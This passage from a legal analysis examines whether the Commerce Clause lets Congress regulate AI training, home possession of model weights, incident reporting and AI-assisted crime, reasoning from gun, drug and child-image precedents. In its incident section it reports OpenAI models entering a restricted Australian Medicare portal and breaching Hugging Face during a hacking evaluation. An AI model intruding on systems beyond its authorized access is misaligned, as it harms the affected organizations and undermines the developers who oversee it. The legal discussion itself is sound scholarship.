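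But a law on training would regulate an activity because its tools had once crossed state lines, rather than punish possession of the tools themselves. Congress has done this before, in the law against possessing child sexual abuse images, which covers images made with "materials" that had crossed a state line. In *United States v. Rodia* (1999), the Third Circuit called that element "almost useless" as a limit, since practically all cameras and film have moved between states. It upheld the law anyway because of the combined effect of local possession on the interstate market. If other courts took that view, an AI law that relied only on the chips' past movement between states would still need aggregation.

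*Jones v. United States* (2000) supports the same conclusion. Jones threw a firebomb into his cousin's house in Indiana, and prosecutors charged him under a federal arson law covering buildings "used in" interstate commerce or in an activity affecting it. They argued that the law applied because the house secured a mortgage from an Oklahoma lender, carried insurance from a Wisconsin company and received natural gas from outside Indiana. A unanimous Court reversed the conviction one week after *Morrison*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that "used" means active employment for commercial purposes, and that the government's reading would cover nearly every building in the country. The Court chose the narrower reading partly to avoid a constitutional question under *Lopez*.

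*Jones* weakens one argument for federal power over AI. *Constitutional Collision* (2026), an article by the law firm MBHB, suggests that using a model resembles the marijuana use in *Raich* because it consumes bandwidth and electricity, which are sold in interstate markets. But the house in *Jones* used gas from an interstate market, and the Court held that this was not enough to bring it under the federal arson law. If buying electricity made an activity commercial, almost everything people do indoors would be commercial.

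### Is every car an instrumentality?

The current dispute over the instrumentalities power is about kidnappers' use of cars. Since 2006 the federal kidnapping law has covered anyone who uses "any means, facility, or instrumentality" of interstate commerce to commit the crime. Prosecutors in New Mexico alleged that Jerrold Chavarria and Jerry Romero kidnapped and murdered a woman, and the indictment's only link to commerce was their use of a motor vehicle, a Jeep.

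The Tenth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the indictment in June 2025. Judge Timothy Tymkovich, who had sat on the *Schaefer* panel, wrote that an instrumentality must serve commerce, not just any purpose. The Supreme Court had treated the telegraph as an instrumentality in 1877 partly because more than 80 percent of messages concerned business, and trains and aircraft almost always carry paying passengers or freight. He wrote that many motor vehicles, such as lawnmowers, electric scooters and motorized wheelchairs, have no such role. He also suggested that a thing can stop being an instrumentality as people use it less for commerce and more for personal purposes.

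Five months later a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit held the opposite in *United States v. Bryan*, the case of the men who chased and killed Ahmaud Arbery in a Georgia neighborhood. The majority reasoned that automobiles are to highways what railcars are to railroads, so Congress may regulate even their local use. The defendants in *Bryan* had not raised a constitutional objection, but in December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit relied on the decision to reject one from Derick Irisha Brown. A jury had convicted her of kidnapping a three-year-old girl using a Toyota that never left Alabama.

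Brown's lawyers, Smith and Banner (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Eleventh Circuit's view would let Congress outlaw double parking. They proposed that a thing should count as an instrumentality in every case only if its dominant use is interstate commerce. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to show how the defendant's own car was used. They conceded that the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits agree with the Eleventh in kidnapping cases.

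The docket in the Supreme Court's *Brown v. United States* (2026) shows that the petition was before the justices at four conferences. They declined it in December 2026. Gooding (2026), in *Gorsuch Challenges Trump DOJ’s View of Federal Power in Supreme Court Case*, reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the refusal but wrote that the Court would probably have to settle the question eventually. He warned that the government's theory might let Congress federalize any crime involving a car. The split therefore remains, with only the Tenth Circuit on Brown's side.

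Large AI data centers would probably count as instrumentalities of interstate commerce under either the Eleventh or the Tenth Circuit's approach, because they mainly serve paying customers in many states, as the telegraph did. A gaming computer in someone's bedroom is more like the family car. Under the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, the computer's internet connection might be enough, while the Tenth Circuit would probably ask what the owner had used it for.

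### A duty in one sentence

The cases suggest how Congress might write a training rule that does not depend on aggregation in most prosecutions. The following sentence is an illustration and comes from no pending bill:

> A person who trains an artificial intelligence model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations shall register the training run with the Secretary of Commerce before it begins, if the person uses the internet or any other facility of interstate or foreign commerce to conduct the run, or intends to offer access to the model in or affecting such commerce.

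| Training run | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One run split between linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia | Yes | The sites exchange data across state lines throughout the run |
| A run in Texas that engineers control from California | Yes | They use the internet to conduct it |
| A run on cloud machines in the customer's own state | Yes, in most circuits | The customer uses the internet, so the prosecutor need not prove that data left the state, as in *Schaefer* |
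| A run by on-site staff, with no outside connection, for a product sold nationally | Yes | The developer intends to sell access |
| The same isolated run, for a model that never leaves the building | No | The developer uses no interstate facility and plans no sale |
| A student's weekend experiment on a rented machine | No | It is far below the threshold, although she uses the internet |

Congress could cover the isolated run by adding the words "or uses a processor that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce", which would reach practically every machine in the country. This wording would also raise the objections from *Alderman* and *Rodia*, so Congress should put it in a separate clause that a court could strike without affecting the rest.

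The gap hardly matters at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A chip of the kind that Nvidia sold in 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. One such chip would need about 7,900 years to reach the threshold, a machine with eight would need about a thousand years, and 8,000 chips would need nearly a year. Newer chips are several times faster, but a single isolated machine would still be too slow for a run of this size. The developer would need a data center, and training on that scale is probably economic activity anyway.

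The gap is much more serious for a law without a size threshold, such as a ban on possessing a dangerous model or using a particular research method. A person could break that law on one offline computer.

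## Could Congress ban or license a model kept and run at home?

Suppose a woman downloads the weights of an open model to her home computer. She trains it further on her own files until it gets better at finding flaws in software, and uses it to check programs she writes as a hobby. She sells nothing and never gives anyone a copy. Congress then makes it a crime to possess, without a federal license, any model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The statute has no jurisdictional element.

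The download, at least, is realistic. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the license lets people run and fine-tune the model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. One index rated K3 about three points behind the strongest closed model of the time. Fitting all of it in fast memory would take about 49 of the best gaming graphics cards of 2025, so most people at home would run a smaller model or a compressed copy. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar propose comes close to the imagined statute, since it covers possession and lists hacking ability among its precursor traits.

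### Is she doing anything economic?

Keeping a file on a disk is hard to describe as economic activity. The Court in *Lopez* said that possessing a gun in a school zone was not economic activity, and Scalia said the same in *Raich* about simple possession of marijuana.

Modifying the model is different, because the *Raich* definition includes production. Fine-tuning produces new weights with abilities the original lacked, and Monson's plants counted as production although she never meant to sell them. Running the model resembles consumption. Like Filburn, the home user doesn't buy what she would otherwise need, though she doesn't use up the model as he used up his wheat. If she would have paid $20 a month for a commercial service, she saves $240 a year, about a twenty-fifth of what Filburn's extra wheat would be worth today. A hundred thousand people like her would cost AI companies $24 million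 a year.

The government would therefore prefer a statute that bans making, modifying and running such a model as well as possessing it. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach in the cave spider case, a court looks at the act that Congress named, so if the statute banned only possession, the court might not consider her fine-tuning.

She could also argue that free weights are not a commodity with an interstate market, but that argument is weak for capable models. Moonshot's license requires a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that resell access to K3, which makes sense only if the weights have commercial value. Shares in American AI companies fell after Moonshot released the model. In the same month, dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. They argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from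 depending on a single provider, and they called for an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector" (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories wanted less regulation, but Congress can regulate a product that competes for customers in every sector and every state.

Her modified version is a harder case because there might be nobody selling a model with its particular abilities, and the government would have to show that it competes with products in an existing market or could enter one.

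### Homemade machine guns

No court has ruled on a ban on possessing an AI model. The closest decisions concern machine guns. Since 1986, federal law has made it a crime to transfer or possess one, with exceptions for government bodies and for guns lawfully owned before the ban took effect. Like the first school-zone law, the ban has no jurisdictional element, and Congress made no findings when passing it.

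Raymond Rybar, a licensed gun dealer, pleaded guilty to possessing two submachine guns he had sold at a Pennsylvania gun show in 1992, but kept the right to challenge the federal machine gun ban. The Third Circuit ruled against him by two votes to one. Sloviter (1996), in *United States of America v. Raymond Rybar, Jr*, called the ban a "demand-side measure" because if people may not own machine guns, fewer will try to buy them, and the interstate trade will shrink. She found evidence of that trade in the findings Congress had made for its 1968 gun laws. She also thought a nationwide ban would affect the market far more than a ban around schools.

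Samuel Alito, then a judge on that court, dissented. He called the machine gun ban the closest surviving relative of the law in *Lopez* and asked why having a gun on one's own property should be more commercial than having one near a school. He reasoned that practically everything has some interstate market, so on the majority's theory "Congress may ban the purely intrastate possession of just about anything." He also noted that possession does not always follow a sale, because the owner of a lawful semiautomatic weapon can convert it into a machine gun himself.

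Alito would have upheld the ban if Congress had added a jurisdictional element. He might also have upheld it if Congress had found, or government lawyers had shown, that local possession of machine guns helped criminals enough to affect interstate commerce. Sloviter replied that *Lopez* does not require Congress to "play Show and Tell" with the courts. She set home conversion aside as a hypothetical that Congress was not trying to address, since most people who possess a machine gun bought it from someone.

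The case of the woman with the model matches that hypothetical. She started with something lawful, paid nobody for it and converted it herself, so Sloviter's argument about buyers and sellers hardly applies to her.

Robert Stewart's case is much closer. He sold parts kits for .50-caliber rifles over the internet and in a gun magazine. Federal agents searched his home and found 31 firearms, including five machine guns he had machined and assembled himself, and a jury convicted him of possessing the machine guns. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit threw out those convictions over a dissent. As Kozinski (2006) summarized that ruling in *United States v. Stewart*, the ban failed on all four *Morrison* considerations. Possession was not economic, and the statute had neither a jurisdictional element nor congressional findings. The effect on commerce was remote, because Stewart had bought only legal parts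 and nobody had shown that he would have bought a machine gun if he could not build one.

On that reasoning, the woman with the model would probably win too. But the government's case against her would be stronger than its case against Stewart in one respect, because she could easily have paid for a commercial model.

After *Raich*, the Supreme Court set the 2003 decision aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and in 2006 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. Kozinski found that the possession ban was part of a larger scheme. Federal gun law, like federal drug law, sorts products into classes. Some weapons can be transferred freely, others require registration, and machine guns are largely off the market. Congress had added the ban almost twenty years after it set up the scheme, but he saw no reason why it could not start with light rules and fill the gaps later. He read *Raich*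 to mean that Congress can ban possession of an object if it could rationally conclude that the object "might bleed into the interstate market and affect supply and demand", especially where it already regulates that market comprehensively.

Stewart's supporters argued that his guns were unique, as the government's own firearms experts had said of one of them, and so could not overhang the market as wheat or marijuana does. Kozinski answered that everything is unique at some level and that "fungibility is a matter of degree". People who want a machine gun care only whether it works, so a homemade gun is an economic substitute for a commercial one even if its design is unusual. He would presumably say the same of a model fine-tuned at home, provided that it does the same work as models on sale.

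In 2012 the Ninth Circuit applied *Stewart* to a man who had modified an assault rifle into a machine gun. According to a summary by Willamette University (2012), he argued that Congress could not ban homemade machine guns, and the court held that *Stewart* was still good law. His case is the closest match for her fine-tuning because he changed what an existing weapon could do, as she did with an existing model.

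### Files on a disk

The other close precedent concerns digital files. Police found child sexual abuse images on disks in the Florida apartment where James Maxwell rented a room. The federal statute required a link to interstate commerce, which prosecutors established by proving that the disks had been made outside Florida. They did not prove where the images came from.

In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit held that Congress could not punish Maxwell for possessing child pornography. It considered the possession noncommercial, and it thought that requiring proof of the blank disks' interstate travel did almost nothing to limit the statute. The Third Circuit had said much the same of a similar element in *Rodia*. The Supreme Court told the Eleventh Circuit to reconsider after *Raich*, and the court reversed itself. In *United States v. Maxwell* (2006), Judge Tjoflat wrote that much of *Raich* could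 serve as the opinion in Maxwell's case if one replaced marijuana with child pornography. Congress had found a highly organized, multimillion-dollar industry and was trying to eliminate it by banning production, sale, advertising, receipt and possession. It could rationally think that local possession would frustrate that effort.

The Eleventh Circuit later described its holding more broadly. *United States v. Harold Franklin Walters* quotes *Maxwell* for the rule that Congress may regulate all possession of such images within a state, even if the images never crossed a state line and were not made with materials that had. The court applied the same reasoning to two other defendants, Smith and Parton, who produced the images within one state.

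In *Maxwell*, Tjoflat held that a scheme can be comprehensive even if it covers a single product, as long as it regulates the whole market for that product. Congress would not have to regulate all software, or even all AI, to have a comprehensive scheme for frontier models. The case also involved files that cost almost nothing to copy and that people often trade without money. The court still treated them as articles in a market, which somewhat weakens the objection that free weights are nothing like wheat.

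But a possession ban needs to be an essential part of a broader regulatory scheme, and Congress has not enacted one for AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, the executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary program and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. By October, Conner (2026) was writing in *The Many Open Questions* about a "de facto" federal licensing system for AI models, although the administration had not published the framework. Kozinski's tolerance for piecemeal lawmaking does not remove the need for a scheme, because Congress had passed the Gun Control Act long before it banned machine guns. For AI, Congress would have to write the market rules before the possession ban or in the same statute.

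### Does a free file leave a gap?

In some ways the argument that an exemption would undercut the scheme is stronger for model weights than it was for marijuana. If Monson had given away the whole crop from her six plants, a handful of people would have had marijuana for a while. If the woman with the model posts her weights once, everybody who wants them can have them permanently. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they are published. A drug agency can tolerate small leaks from home growers, but a single leak could defeat a licensing scheme for dangerous models.

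Copying also creates the kind of enforcement difficulty that Stevens worried about in *Raich*. Unlike batches of marijuana, copies of a model are identical down to the last bit, so an investigator could tell which model she had but not whether it came from a licensed source.

The leak argument depends on the weights not already being public. She downloaded the original model from a public site, where anyone who might copy it from her can also get it, so exempting her would create no new gap. The government's argument does work for weights stolen from a developer, and for her changes to the model if her fine-tuning gave it a dangerous ability that the public version lacks. It would also work if Congress made Hugging Face and similar sites take a model down, because others could then use any home copy to put it back on the market.

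The arguments about price and supply apply poorly to a free model. Filburn's wheat mattered because more wheat meant cheaper wheat. The price of a free file cannot fall, and home copies cannot create a glut of something that anyone can duplicate at will. Sloviter's reasoning about demand has the same problem. Punishing people who own machine guns deprives dealers of customers, but the woman paid Moonshot nothing, so punishing her would not reduce the company's revenue. The only remaining market effect is the lost subscription, and nobody would pass a law against dangerous models to protect subscription sales.

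A safety motive does not make the law unconstitutional, just as a moral motive did not in *Heart of Atlanta*. But the home user's lawyer would argue that Congress fears what one person might do alone with a powerful model, and that this danger involves no market. If someone used a model to shut down a hospital, the lawyer would say, the harm would be the same whether or not models are bought and sold.

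The government's best argument is that it is regulating a market and that free unlicensed copies would undermine the regulation. If Congress required developers to test their models and remove dangerous abilities, but home users could lawfully restore them, developers would lose customers who wanted those abilities to the untested versions. This argument is close to Kozinski's point about substitutes, and it doesn't depend on the price of the weights. Under current law a lower court would probably accept it, because *Raich* requires so little evidence, but would be much less likely to accept it for a standalone ban. A ban's survival could therefore depend on whether Congress made it part of a broader law, which is the basis of O'Connor's complaint that *Raich* turned *Lopez* into a drafting guide.

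### Capability bans and compute thresholds

Whether anyone like her brings such a case depends mostly on how Congress defines the models it wants to control. A ban based on capability covers a model because of what it can do, regardless of who has it or what they paid. It makes defendants of hobbyists, who have the best arguments under *Lopez*.

A compute threshold for training does not cover people who fine-tune models at home. A week of fine-tuning on a single data center chip of the 2023 generation takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a 400,000th of the 10²⁶ threshold in the main bills. But a threshold can also apply to the model itself, whatever work the person does on it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does this by covering anyone who owns a large enough system. Under that bill, only the jurisdictional element would exclude a home user who owns one.

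The table applies the appeals decisions to five ways of writing the law. The predictions rest on analogy with guns, drugs and images.

| What Congress enacts | Does it cover the home user? | Likely result under current law |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on possessing models with a listed ability, with no other AI rules | Yes | Vulnerable, because it supports no market regulation, as in *Lopez* |
| The same ban inside a statute that licenses developers and sellers | Yes | Probably valid, as in *Stewart* and *Maxwell* |
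| The same ban, limited to models obtained over the internet | Yes, because she downloaded hers | Probably valid without aggregation |
| A duty to register training runs above 10²⁶ operations | No | She has no reason to sue |
| Duties on anyone who owns a model trained above 10²⁶ operations, with no link to commerce | Yes, if her model is large enough | Depends on the surrounding scheme, like the capability ban |

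If the ban stood alone, a home user could bring a facial challenge, as Lopez did. The government would reply that companies hold most of the models with the listed ability and that she is one of the edge cases Judge Brasher described in the Corporate Transparency Act litigation. If the ban were part of a licensing statute, she could realistically bring only an as-applied challenge. Judge Tjoflat predicted that successful as-applied challenges to a valid comprehensive scheme would be "the rare exception", and he declined to say whether any could succeed.

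The internet element would protect the law while requiring Congress to give up the least. It would also meet the main objection in Alito's *Rybar* dissent, which matters because he joined the Supreme Court in 2006 and no majority there has ruled on the machine gun ban under the Commerce Clause. The law would not cover a person who got a copy from a neighbor on a portable drive, but that gap is much smaller than the one left by exempting all home users.

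Congress needs the same power to license possession as to ban it, but a license would be easier to defend. Under Scalia's approach, a short registration form is easier to justify than a prison sentence. Congress could also license the sites that distribute weights instead of the people who run models at home. Khawam argues that export controls on open models can still work if the government applies them at the right choke points. A large hosting company that serves every state is an obvious choke point, and regulating it would raise no aggregation problem.

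Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic about federal power over open models in general, arguing that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. The commerce decisions do not look like the main obstacle. Since *Raich*, the appeals courts have let Congress ban homemade machine guns and locally made child pornography, and a licensing statute that covered home copies of dangerous models would fit the same pattern. The path could still be narrow for other reasons, including the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Under the commerce power, the proposal most at risk is a ban on mere possession, but Congress can avoid that risk by careful drafting as long as *Raich* stands.

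## Could Congress regulate AI incidents and the harm they cause?

A licensing rule or a possession ban applies before anyone gets hurt. Congress could also respond to harm by making developers report incidents, letting victims sue, or creating a federal crime of harming someone with the help of AI. The reporting duty is the easiest of these laws to defend under the commerce power because it regulates a business, and the crime is the hardest because it would cover much the same conduct as the law in *Morrison*.

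The government's task is easier when an incident crosses a border, as two prominent ones did in 2026. On June 18 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported. In July Hugging Face disclosed a security incident, and on July 21 OpenAI said its models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous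 Hack* (2026).

One incident involved foreign commerce, and the other very probably involved interstate commerce, since OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York. Federal hacking law also protects computers connected to the internet without requiring proof that a particular intrusion crossed a state line.

Some incidents will be mostly local. For example, a man in Ohio might run an open-weight model offline on his own computer, ask it how to make his neighbor ill, and follow its advice with products from his garage, putting the neighbor in the hospital for a week. No data would leave the house, and Ohio already punishes poisoning.

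### Reporting duties

Congress could require the developer of that model to report the poisoning after learning of it. The duty would apply to the developer's business, so it would not matter that the crime took place on one street. Federal product safety law has worked this way since the 1970s. A manufacturer that learns its lamps have a dangerous defect must tell the government, even if the only fire they caused was in one house in Toledo. The Eleventh Circuit's Corporate Transparency Act ruling also supports such a duty, since it let Congress demand information from companies because they operate as businesses.

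In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion. The 15-day deadline in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would run from discovery, so it would depend on when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened. The developer would report to the Commerce Department, and the duty would not by itself require it to warn the organization whose computers its model had entered. Congress could add that requirement without raising a new question under the commerce power.

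The reporting duty would be harder to defend if it applied to "any person" who learned of a harmful use of AI. It would then cover a poisoning victim's sister, or a neighbor who saw the poisoner at the door, even though neither had made or sold anything. NFIB v. Sebelius, the 2012 health insurance decision, bars Congress from using the commerce power to compel people to act merely because their inaction affects commerce. Limiting the duty to companies that develop, host or sell access to models avoids this problem.

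### Suing the seller and suing the attacker

A House Democrat has floated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Like the law in *Morrison*, such a bill would give private people a right to damages. But Brzonkala sued two students over an assault, while the neighbor in Toledo would be suing a company over a product it put on a national market. The prospect of paying damages would affect how the company designs and sells that product.

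Congress has legislated on this kind of liability for more than a century. In 1906 it gave injured railroad employees a right to sue their employers. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1908 because it also covered employees whose work had nothing to do with interstate commerce. Congress passed a narrower version a few months later, and the Court upheld it in 1912.

A closer precedent is a 2008 Second Circuit decision on gun lawsuits. In 2005 Congress had barred most suits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. New York City, which was suing the industry, argued that the law exceeded the commerce power. The court disagreed because the law, unlike the gun ban in *Lopez*, regulated an industry. The shootings behind the lawsuits were as violent and non-economic as the assault in *Morrison*, but the court focused on the companies selling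 the guns. If Congress can remove liability from companies that sell a dangerous product, it can presumably impose it too, though the court did not have to decide that.

The argument is weaker against a defendant who sells nothing, such as a hobbyist who posts a modified model for free, and it fails if the neighbor sues the poisoner. A federal right to sue anyone who injures another person with the help of AI would closely resemble the section that the Court struck down in *Morrison*. It would replace the gender motive with the use of AI, and neither makes an assault an economic activity.

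When Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022, it gave victims a right to sue a person who discloses their intimate images without consent. Unlike the section Brzonkala sued under, this one applies only if the disclosure is in or affects interstate or foreign commerce, or uses a means or facility of that commerce. A right to sue people who misuse AI could include the same requirement. It would then cover harm done over the internet, but probably not the poisoning in Toledo.

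The hacking statute already lets victims sue intruders, but it excludes claims for negligent design of software, so Hugging Face would struggle to use it against a company whose model broke in without instructions. Congress could allow such suits with little risk of exceeding the commerce power, since the defendant is a business and the intrusion happened over the internet.

### A crime of doing harm with AI

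If Congress made it a federal crime to injure anyone with the help of an AI model, without requiring a link to commerce, it could support the law with a long record of medical bills, lost working days and people too frightened to go online. These losses might total billions of dollars a year.

Congress had a record of that kind in *Morrison*, but the Supreme Court found it inadequate because a theory that let Congress regulate one kind of violent crime would let it regulate every kind. AI-assisted violence is also one kind of violent crime, so a larger estimate of its cost would not answer that objection.

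AI may enable crimes that would not otherwise happen, and supporters might argue that this makes it different, but the same is true of guns, and it did not save the law in *Lopez*. Ohio can prosecute the poisoner in the same way whether he got his idea from a model, a book or another person.

The government might also argue, as it did in *Raich*, that the law is part of a comprehensive scheme. Drug law regulates a product from manufacture to consumption, so an AI statute could license developers and also forbid harmful uses. But the ban on harmful uses would be harder to tie to the licensing rules. Marijuana grown at home could leak into the national market and undermine the ban on sales, while a poisoning in Toledo does not make it harder for federal officials to test models or license the companies that sell them. A court might accept a ban on removing a model's safeguards as part of the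 scheme, because an unsafe copy can spread, but an assault committed with the model has a much weaker connection to the market rules.

Some AI crimes are economic in themselves. Using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is one example, and federal law already covers wire fraud. The *Perez* decision on loan-sharking would support a law against extortion with AI. *Morrison* is mainly a problem for laws against violence, harassment and sabotage that people commit for reasons other than money.

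### A punch in an Amazon warehouse

Congress wrote the Hate Crimes Prevention Act of 2009 with *Lopez* and *Morrison* in mind. For attacks based on sexual orientation, gender, disability and certain other traits, prosecutors must prove one of several links to commerce. A House report expressed hope that prosecutions would not be "mired in constitutional litigation".

On May 22, 2015, at an Amazon fulfillment center in Chester, Virginia, James Hill approached his coworker Curtis Tibbs from behind and punched him repeatedly in the face. Hill told investigators he did it because Tibbs was gay. Virginia's hate crime law did not cover sexual orientation, so the local prosecutor asked the federal government to take the case. Tibbs had been packing goods for shipment, and the government relied on the part of the federal Hate Crimes Prevention Act that covers attacks that disrupt the victim's work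 or business.

A jury convicted Hill, but the trial judge set the verdict aside on Commerce Clause grounds. The effect on Amazon had been tiny. The company closed the area for 30 to 45 minutes to clean up blood, Tibbs missed the rest of his shift, and the warehouse met its packing deadlines.

The Fourth Circuit restored the conviction 2–1 in *United States v. Hill* (2019). Writing for the majority, Judge Wynn reasoned from *Taylor*, the drug robbery case, and from decisions on arson at business premises that when Congress may regulate an economic activity, it may also punish violence that interferes with it. The size of the disruption did not matter, because Congress could reasonably conclude that assaults on people at work, taken together, substantially affect commerce. He answered *Morrison* by pointing to the jurisdictional element, which kept the Act from covering all hate crimes. The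 Act would not have applied, he wrote, if Hill had attacked Tibbs at a private home while Tibbs was doing nothing related to commerce.

Judge Agee dissented. He thought that a punch was not economic activity, and that this part of the Act did not limit prosecutors to commerce that Congress can regulate, since it does not use the word "interstate".

The Supreme Court had confined *Taylor* to robbers who target drug dealers, but the Fourth Circuit majority turned it into a general rule about violence that disrupts business. The majority also added up the effects of violent acts, which *Morrison* forbids when those effects are the law's only support. The two judges disagree mainly about whether the jurisdictional element supplies enough additional support. The decision binds federal courts only in Virginia, West Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, but it is the best available authority for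 an AI misuse crime that covers attacks on people at work. An attacker who used a model to shut down a clinic's appointment system would clearly be interfering with economic activity.

Congress chose a different link in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes, a harm that AI has made much more common. The offense requires the defendant to use an "interactive computer service", which covers social networks and websites. That requirement should be enough to bring the offense within the commerce power under the appeals decisions that treat the internet as a facility or channel of interstate commerce, and prosecutors would not need to add up the economic cost of humiliating people. The Act does not cover a student who makes a fake nude image of a classmate on his own computer, prints it and tapes it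 to a locker, because he has not used an online service to publish it. Only state law covers him.

The poisoner in Toledo is a useful test of the links to interstate commerce Congress has already used. The answers are inferences, because no court has applied any of these links to a crime committed with an AI model.

| Link that prosecutors must prove | Existing law | Would it cover the Toledo poisoning? |
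|---|---|---|
| The attack interfered with the victim's economic activity | Hate Crimes Prevention Act | No, if the neighbor was at home and not working |
| The defendant published through an online service | Take It Down Act | No |
| The defendant used a facility of interstate commerce in connection with the attack | Hate Crimes Prevention Act | Perhaps, if downloading the model beforehand counts |
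| The defendant used a weapon that had crossed a state line | Hate Crimes Prevention Act | Probably, if the poison came from another state |

The last link is the broadest and the most open to challenge. The Fourth Circuit cited a 2014 case in which a federal judge in Oregon upheld a hate crime charge over an attack with a weapon that had moved between states. The judge remarked that the Act might be unconstitutional as applied to an attacker who used no weapon, or one that had not moved between states. A model that only gave advice is hard to describe as a weapon. Congress could avoid that argument by naming the model in the statute and requiring proof that it had moved in interstate commerce, but it would then rely on the theory that Justice Thomas attacked in *Alderman*.

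### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

A law against misuse can also fail because a court reads it more narrowly than it is written. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, pregnant. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered another toxic chemical on Amazon. Between November 2006 and June 2007, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes noticed the chemicals every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

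Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon. The weapons charge came from a 1998 law that carried out an international treaty. The law defined a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, with an exception for peaceful purposes. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

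In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the federal chemical weapons law did not cover a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on surfaces she expected a rival to touch. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, reasoned that Congress normally leaves local crime to the states, so courts should require a clear sign that it meant to do otherwise before reading a broad definition to include such crime. He wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon, and a law about war and terrorism would become "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime".

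The decision in *Bond* did not limit the commerce power. The government had given up its commerce argument in the trial court and defended the law under the treaty power. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* points out that the commerce question was not before the justices. Three justices would have gone further than Roberts and held that the treaty power did not allow Congress to punish Bond.

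For AI, the lesson of *Bond* is mostly about drafting. Many definitions of an AI system are as broad as the 1998 definition of a toxic chemical, and could include a spelling checker or a car's navigation system. If Congress made it a crime to "use an artificial intelligence system to cause harm", the law would cover a man who asked a chatbot to help him write a cruel letter to his ex-wife. A court could follow *Bond* and read the law to exclude local misconduct, and the poisoner in Toledo, whose crime resembles Bond's but did more harm, might well escape it. Congress could prevent that reading by stating clearly that it meant to include local assaults. But the court would then have to decide whether Congress has the power to do so, and if the law had no commerce element, it would probably hold under *Morrison* that Congress does not.

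*Bond* is more helpful to a narrow law. Roberts wrote that the federal government has a substantial interest in punishing terrorism and "acts with the potential to cause mass suffering", and that such crimes have not traditionally been left mainly to the states. He mentioned an earlier defendant who had enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people. A crime limited to AI-assisted attacks on that scale would be much further from what states ordinarily prosecute than a general ban on harmful use would be. But Roberts did not say which listed power would support such a crime, so Congress would still need an argument about commerce.

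### One event that is large enough by itself

Congress might argue that it doesn't need to add up the effects of many AI incidents, because one could be severe enough. *Morrison* bars Congress from regulating non-economic violent crime based solely on its "aggregate effect on interstate commerce". Suppose someone uses a model to help make a dangerous virus and releases it in one city for reasons that have nothing to do with money. During the Covid pandemic, American economic output fell by about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2020. An engineered outbreak of similar severity would substantially affect commerce even if it were the only one.

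The government would not need this argument for an attack on a power grid, a bank network or an airline, because Congress can protect the channels and instrumentalities of commerce directly. The argument matters for attacks on people that disrupt the economy as a side effect.

The text of *Morrison* and the reason for its rule both support the government here. The rule was meant to stop Congress from reaching ordinary crime through a long chain of small effects. The chain from an epidemic to closed factories is short, and very few crimes could cause anything similar. A law against causing a national disaster would leave murder, assault and family law with the states. The steel strike that Chief Justice Hughes feared in *Jones & Laughlin* had not happened either, but he still accepted that Congress could act to prevent it.

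The objection is that a criminal law must also deal with attackers who fail and with conduct that is merely risky. An attacker whose virus never leaves the laboratory has had no effect on commerce. To find a substantial effect, the government has to multiply the possible loss by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $10 million, about 1,600 times the value of Filburn's extra wheat. This reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything, because a quarrel between neighbors, a school biology lesson or a decision to leave a child unsupervised might each have some minute chance of leading to a catastrophe. The *Lopez* majority would have rejected a theory that covered them all.

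The calculation also depends on aggregation. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster almost always causes no loss, and very rarely causes the full $10 trillion. The $10 million is an average over a million such acts, so a court that relied on it would still be aggregating similar conduct.

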